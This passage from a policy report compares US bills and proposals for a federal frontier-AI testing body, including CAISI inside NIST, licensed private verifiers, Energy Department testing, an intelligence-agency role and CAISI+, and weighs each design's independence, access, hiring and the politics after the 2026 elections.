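H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would keep CAISI inside NIST and make its current tasks legal duties. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a draft dated June 22, would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its director would make voluntary agreements with developers for classified or unclassified tests and evaluate American and foreign systems. The draft rules out any regulatory or enforcement power.

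The bill would give CAISI more influence, though. White House staff would have to include its director in any interagency process they convene on AI policy, and the director could send findings straight to the National Security Council. The inclusion requirement would have made it hard for officials to leave CAISI out of the Friday morning meeting on Fable, unless they argued that the meeting was about one company, not policy.

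Information that developers share would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate them. These protections should make developers more willing to cooperate, but they could also hinder the government in an emergency. If a developer shared records showing that its model was dangerous, the Commerce Department might not be able to rely on them in an export control letter. It is unclear whether the ban on regulatory use would also cover results that CAISI produces itself, since those aren't obviously information that the company "shared".

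The draft protects the center's independence less well. It lets the director decide whether to publish an evaluation, which would make another halt on publishing harder to justify. But the director would have no fixed term, so the White House could again remove one after four days. The whole section would also expire five years after becoming law.

The draft bill would let CAISI hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000. The bill authorizes $20 million a year, enough for about 44 people at IFP's cost per employee, so about a third of the staff could receive the higher pay. In a center of 185 people, 15 would be far too few. Roll Call reports that Representative Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number.

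The Senate has a similar bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, from two Democrats and two Republicans. It would write CAISI into law and expand hiring authority for technical experts. It would also create testbeds at the national laboratories and prize competitions for AI research, according to MeriTalk.

### An office that licenses private auditors

The draft Great American AI Act would instead have CAISI license "independent verification organizations", private groups that audit AI developers. The Accord's auditors, by contrast, don't need a license. Transformer reports that the act would also move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic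 risk and hire a licensed verifier to check whether the plan was good enough and whether the developer followed it. CAISI could revoke the license of a verifier that lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

Transformer notes that developers wouldn't have to follow the verifier's advice. However, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a supportive opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous to release.

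The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills, and the auditing provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with a considerably different design. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, receive incident reports and write the rules. The summary doesn't mention CAISI or say that the under secretary would have any testers. Only "very large" developers would need a verifier for continuous assessment. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

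The FRONTIER Act also contains the shutdown power that current law lacks. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. "Catastrophic" means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

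No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. That would apparently rule out another export control letter like the one in June, if the reason for it was an imminent catastrophe. But the bill doesn't guarantee sound technical advice. The same secretary who signed the June letter would decide, and the summary includes no requirement that he consult government testers first.

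### Compulsory testing at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would put testing in the Energy Department. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require it for developers whose systems cross a set threshold of computing power, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The security company ObjectSecurity says the program would include red-team attacks and, in some cases, classified tests. The bill would bar developers from releasing a covered system without complying, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for violations.

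As ObjectSecurity describes it, the ban applies only to developers that don't meet the program's obligations. A company that submitted its model and cooperated fully would seem to have complied, even if the model did badly. The ban would solve the problem of access but leave open what happens after an alarming result.

The Energy Department would be good at protecting secrets and hiring because of its weapons laboratories. Its independence is less certain because it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would be judging its own partners.

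### A lead role for the intelligence agencies

The June order already implements part of this design by having the NSA's director decide which models count as covered. None of the bills above would make that role permanent, and a president could end it with another order.

Intelligence agencies know the most about foreign programs and attackers, and they depend less on the goodwill of AI companies than CAISI does. But access to models under the June order is still voluntary, and a developer with many foreign customers may not want to tell them that an American spy agency had its model first. The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it might want to use a model whose hacking ability it should report as a danger. Outsiders couldn't easily tell which consideration had shaped an assessment, because the assessments are classified.

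The NSA can hire people who know how to attack computers, but most biologists wouldn't look for work there. Senator Mark Warner, who may soon chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants NIST to lead testing instead, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). His position is notable because the committee's chairman would be a natural advocate for the intelligence agencies.

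### CAISI+

In 2025, a fellow at the Federation of American Scientists proposed the most ambitious version of a civilian tester, called "CAISI+". It would have 80 to 150 technical staff. Of its total staff, 40 to 60 percent would work on research and evaluation, and 25 to 35 percent on security, including red-teaming. By law, its director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, and could send them formal warnings like those for terrorism.

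The center's own computers are the hardest part to build. Some tests require a model's weights, and a developer will not want to give them to an office if a foreign government could steal them from it. The memo therefore calls for a facility with no connection to outside networks, secure enough to withstand the most capable state attackers. It would need only 128 to 512 advanced processors, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its Llama models.

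Each of the processors Meta used has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 128 of them have about 10,000 gigabytes, enough to hold a very large model. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Testers could run a few copies at once, although long tasks use a lot of extra memory. Less sensitive tests would run on the Energy Department's machines.

The memo estimates the setup cost at $155 million to $275 million and says that nobody yet knows how to secure a data center to that level. It called for full capacity by early 2027, with construction starting 12 to 18 months after work began. Congress has not funded the facility, so it cannot meet that date. If work began in January 2027, construction would start in 2028 on the same schedule.

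CAISI+ would begin with voluntary testing. According to the memo, it might later need powers such as demanding access to models and subpoenaing evidence after an accident, as the National Transportation Safety Board can after a plane crash. A Republican bill from November would put an accident board at CISA instead. The board could investigate AI-linked cyber incidents but not regulate anyone, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

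### How the designs compare

| Design | Access to companies | Access to secrets | Independence | Ability to hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI by law, inside NIST | Voluntary, with strong confidentiality | Borrowed from other agencies | Protected by law, but the director is easy to remove | 15 posts above normal pay |
| Commerce office and licensed auditors | Compulsory for the largest developers | Poor, unless auditors get clearances | Developers hire their own auditors | Auditors can pay market salaries |
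| Energy Department program | Compulsory | Very good, especially on nuclear weapons | Outside Commerce, but a partner of AI companies | Good, through laboratory contractors |
| Intelligence agencies | Voluntary | Best | Little outside checking | Good for hacking, poor for biology |
| CAISI+ | Voluntary at first | Good, once it has a secure facility | Outside reviews by GAO and the National Academies | Special hiring and pay rules |

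None of the designs does well on all four questions, but some gaps are easier to fill than others. A civilian center can get classified knowledge from partners, as CAISI does when a weapons laboratory writes the questions for a test, but partners can't make it independent if its director answers to someone with a stake in the result. That favors a civilian tester with legal protection and cleared partners over a lead role for the NSA. Congress can also decide whether to compel access separately from choosing a department, because it could require developers to give their models to CAISI just as easily as to the Energy Department.

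Transformer reports that some House members have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State Department. H.R. 9363 allows but does not require the Secretary of Commerce to study a move, and only to another part of the Commerce Department.

### What the elections change

| Bill | Latest known step |
|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026 |
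| Future of AI Innovation Act | Senators introduced it on February 26, 2026; a Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024 |
| Great American AI Act | Sponsors released a draft on June 4, 2026, then split it up |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senators introduced it in September 2025; no reported committee vote |

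In September, Obernolte hoped the House could combine the pieces and vote on them in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). None had reached the floor by then. Congress came back from Thanksgiving for a final three weeks with government funding still unsettled, according to National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January dies, and its sponsors have to start again, even if it cleared committee unanimously, as H.R. 9363 did.

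Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their margins at 259 to 173 at least in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a Trump veto. Any law in the next two years will therefore need either the president's signature or many Republican votes against him.

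The elections have already affected the FRONTIER Act. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own catastrophic-risk duties. On November 19, Trahan released a new outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The industry's main reason to support the bill had been that it would override state laws, so the new version will probably gain Democrats and lose Republicans.

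Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a federal agency for AI risks. Trump is very unlikely to sign that. A bill that only writes CAISI into law has better prospects, because members of both parties voted for one in June and it does not address state laws.

### Can a department that promotes commerce judge safety?

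The Commerce Department's stated mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". Critics think this conflicts with finding faults in one of the country's most valuable industries. Their concern is reasonable, because when CAISI's tests favored American models in 2025, the Secretary of Commerce used the results to celebrate American dominance.

People who want to keep CAISI at NIST reply that companies cooperate with the institute because it measures things and doesn't punish anyone. The June case also complicates the criticism. The Commerce Department was too quick to act on the wishes of the president's advisers when it took a leading American product offline on disputed evidence, and moving CAISI to another cabinet department would not protect it from those advisers.

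Nuclear power is the best-known precedent for separating regulation from promotion. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate it. By the early 1970s, critics, including some of the commission's own scientists, accused it of playing down doubts about reactor safety. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion and research to an agency that soon became part of the Energy Department.

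The split only partly succeeded. Five years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the old commission. Other critics say the regulator became so cautious that it made reactors slow and expensive to build. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission so that its licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

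The nuclear case supports separating the job of promoting a technology from the power to license or block it. It offers less support for moving CAISI now, because CAISI only runs tests and has no licensing power. It is also an awkward argument for moving CAISI to the Energy Department, which inherited the job of promoting nuclear power.

### Is testing worth funding without the power to act?

People who doubt it can point to Fable, where CAISI's tests seem to have made little difference to the decision. They can also point to OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026), which calls for a stronger CAISI. Khan (2026) examines the proposal clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and finds that CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed CAISI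 would miss many deadlines, so the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI could keep up.

Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stronger plan that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an aircraft.

Others think testing has to come first because the tests aren't good enough to support a ban. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the development of better AI). An automatic ban can be unfair even when the test is fairly good. If only about 30 percent of the testers' warnings were correct, as in the earlier example, a ban on every flagged model would block more than two safe models for each dangerous one.

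Developers might also share less with testers who could punish them. Compulsory testing would reduce this problem, but an unwilling company can still hand over a model without explaining how to get its best performance.

UK AISI has found weaknesses without having any power to block a model, which is good evidence that testing is worth funding by itself. An emergency power would still be useful for the rare developer that refuses to fix a serious problem. The FRONTIER Act suggests a sensible way to combine the two, by giving the power to someone other than the tester and attaching an expiry date. But it lacks a duty to get the testers' opinion before using that power.

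### Do private auditors replace public testers?

Supporters of licensed verifiers say the science is changing too quickly for a government office or a fixed rule to keep up. The opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues against simply funding CAISI to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet." King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the FRONTIER Act because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this model, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Verifiers could also pay higher salaries than the government can.

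Competition among verifiers could weaken standards because developers choose and pay their own verifiers. A verifier known to be strict could lose customers to a lenient one, as happened with the agencies that rated mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. The Great American AI Act draft would make this worse by protecting verifiers from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, which is hard to reconcile with accountability for outcomes. The FRONTIER Act summary mentions no such protection, and the act would have GAO report every year on whether verifiers are still independent of the industry.

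Khan questions whether the market is necessary. There are only about five frontier developers, so the government might assess them faster and more independently than an industry that Congress would have to create.

For decades, the FAA has delegated much of its certification work to approved employees of aircraft manufacturers, who check their own companies' work on its behalf, because it could never hire enough engineers to check every part. The system has a good record overall. American passenger airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025.

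Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both, new software pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and FAA engineers did not fully understand the change. House investigators also found that in a 2016 survey of Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf, about two in five respondents said they had felt undue pressure. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more say over which company employees could act for it and banned companies from interfering with them.

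AI verifiers would at least be outside the companies they audit. But the aviation case suggests that auditors reduce public testers' routine work while making the testers' expertise more important. An official who can't test a model can't tell whether a verifier's methods are obsolete, or notice that a developer changed the model after the audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would similarly have the federal government define "adequate" safety and use independent checks to verify compliance. Another practical danger is that verifiers would recruit from the same small group of experts as CAISI and could outbid it.

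### Would a stronger center help large firms or slow useful work?

Skeptics of federal oversight worry most that it will hinder innovation. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, wants a single national standard but warns that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", Broadband Breakfast reports. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, objects instead to federal override of state laws, which he calls a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

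Rules could also protect the biggest companies from competition. Khan compares compulsory audits and tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. An established developer already has a compliance department, while a small rival might have to hire auditors with money it needs for computers. It is a little suspicious that, according to Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat quoted by Saxena, large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits.

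The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this by placing the heaviest duties on the richest companies. But its thresholds are flawed because a developer counts as "large" only if its revenue exceeds $50 million. A laboratory with billions from investors but no product would escape the annual audit, though it would still have to report serious incidents. The under secretary could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary includes no power to lower them.

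An informal system doesn't obviously help small companies either. Amazon's chief executive could take his concerns about Fable directly to White House officials, but a start-up would have had trouble getting the same attention. Published rules and a public tester would make a start-up's obligations clearer. If CAISI charged only the largest developers for testing, as the Great American AI Act's fee provision might allow, testing would also cost a start-up much less than hiring a private auditor.
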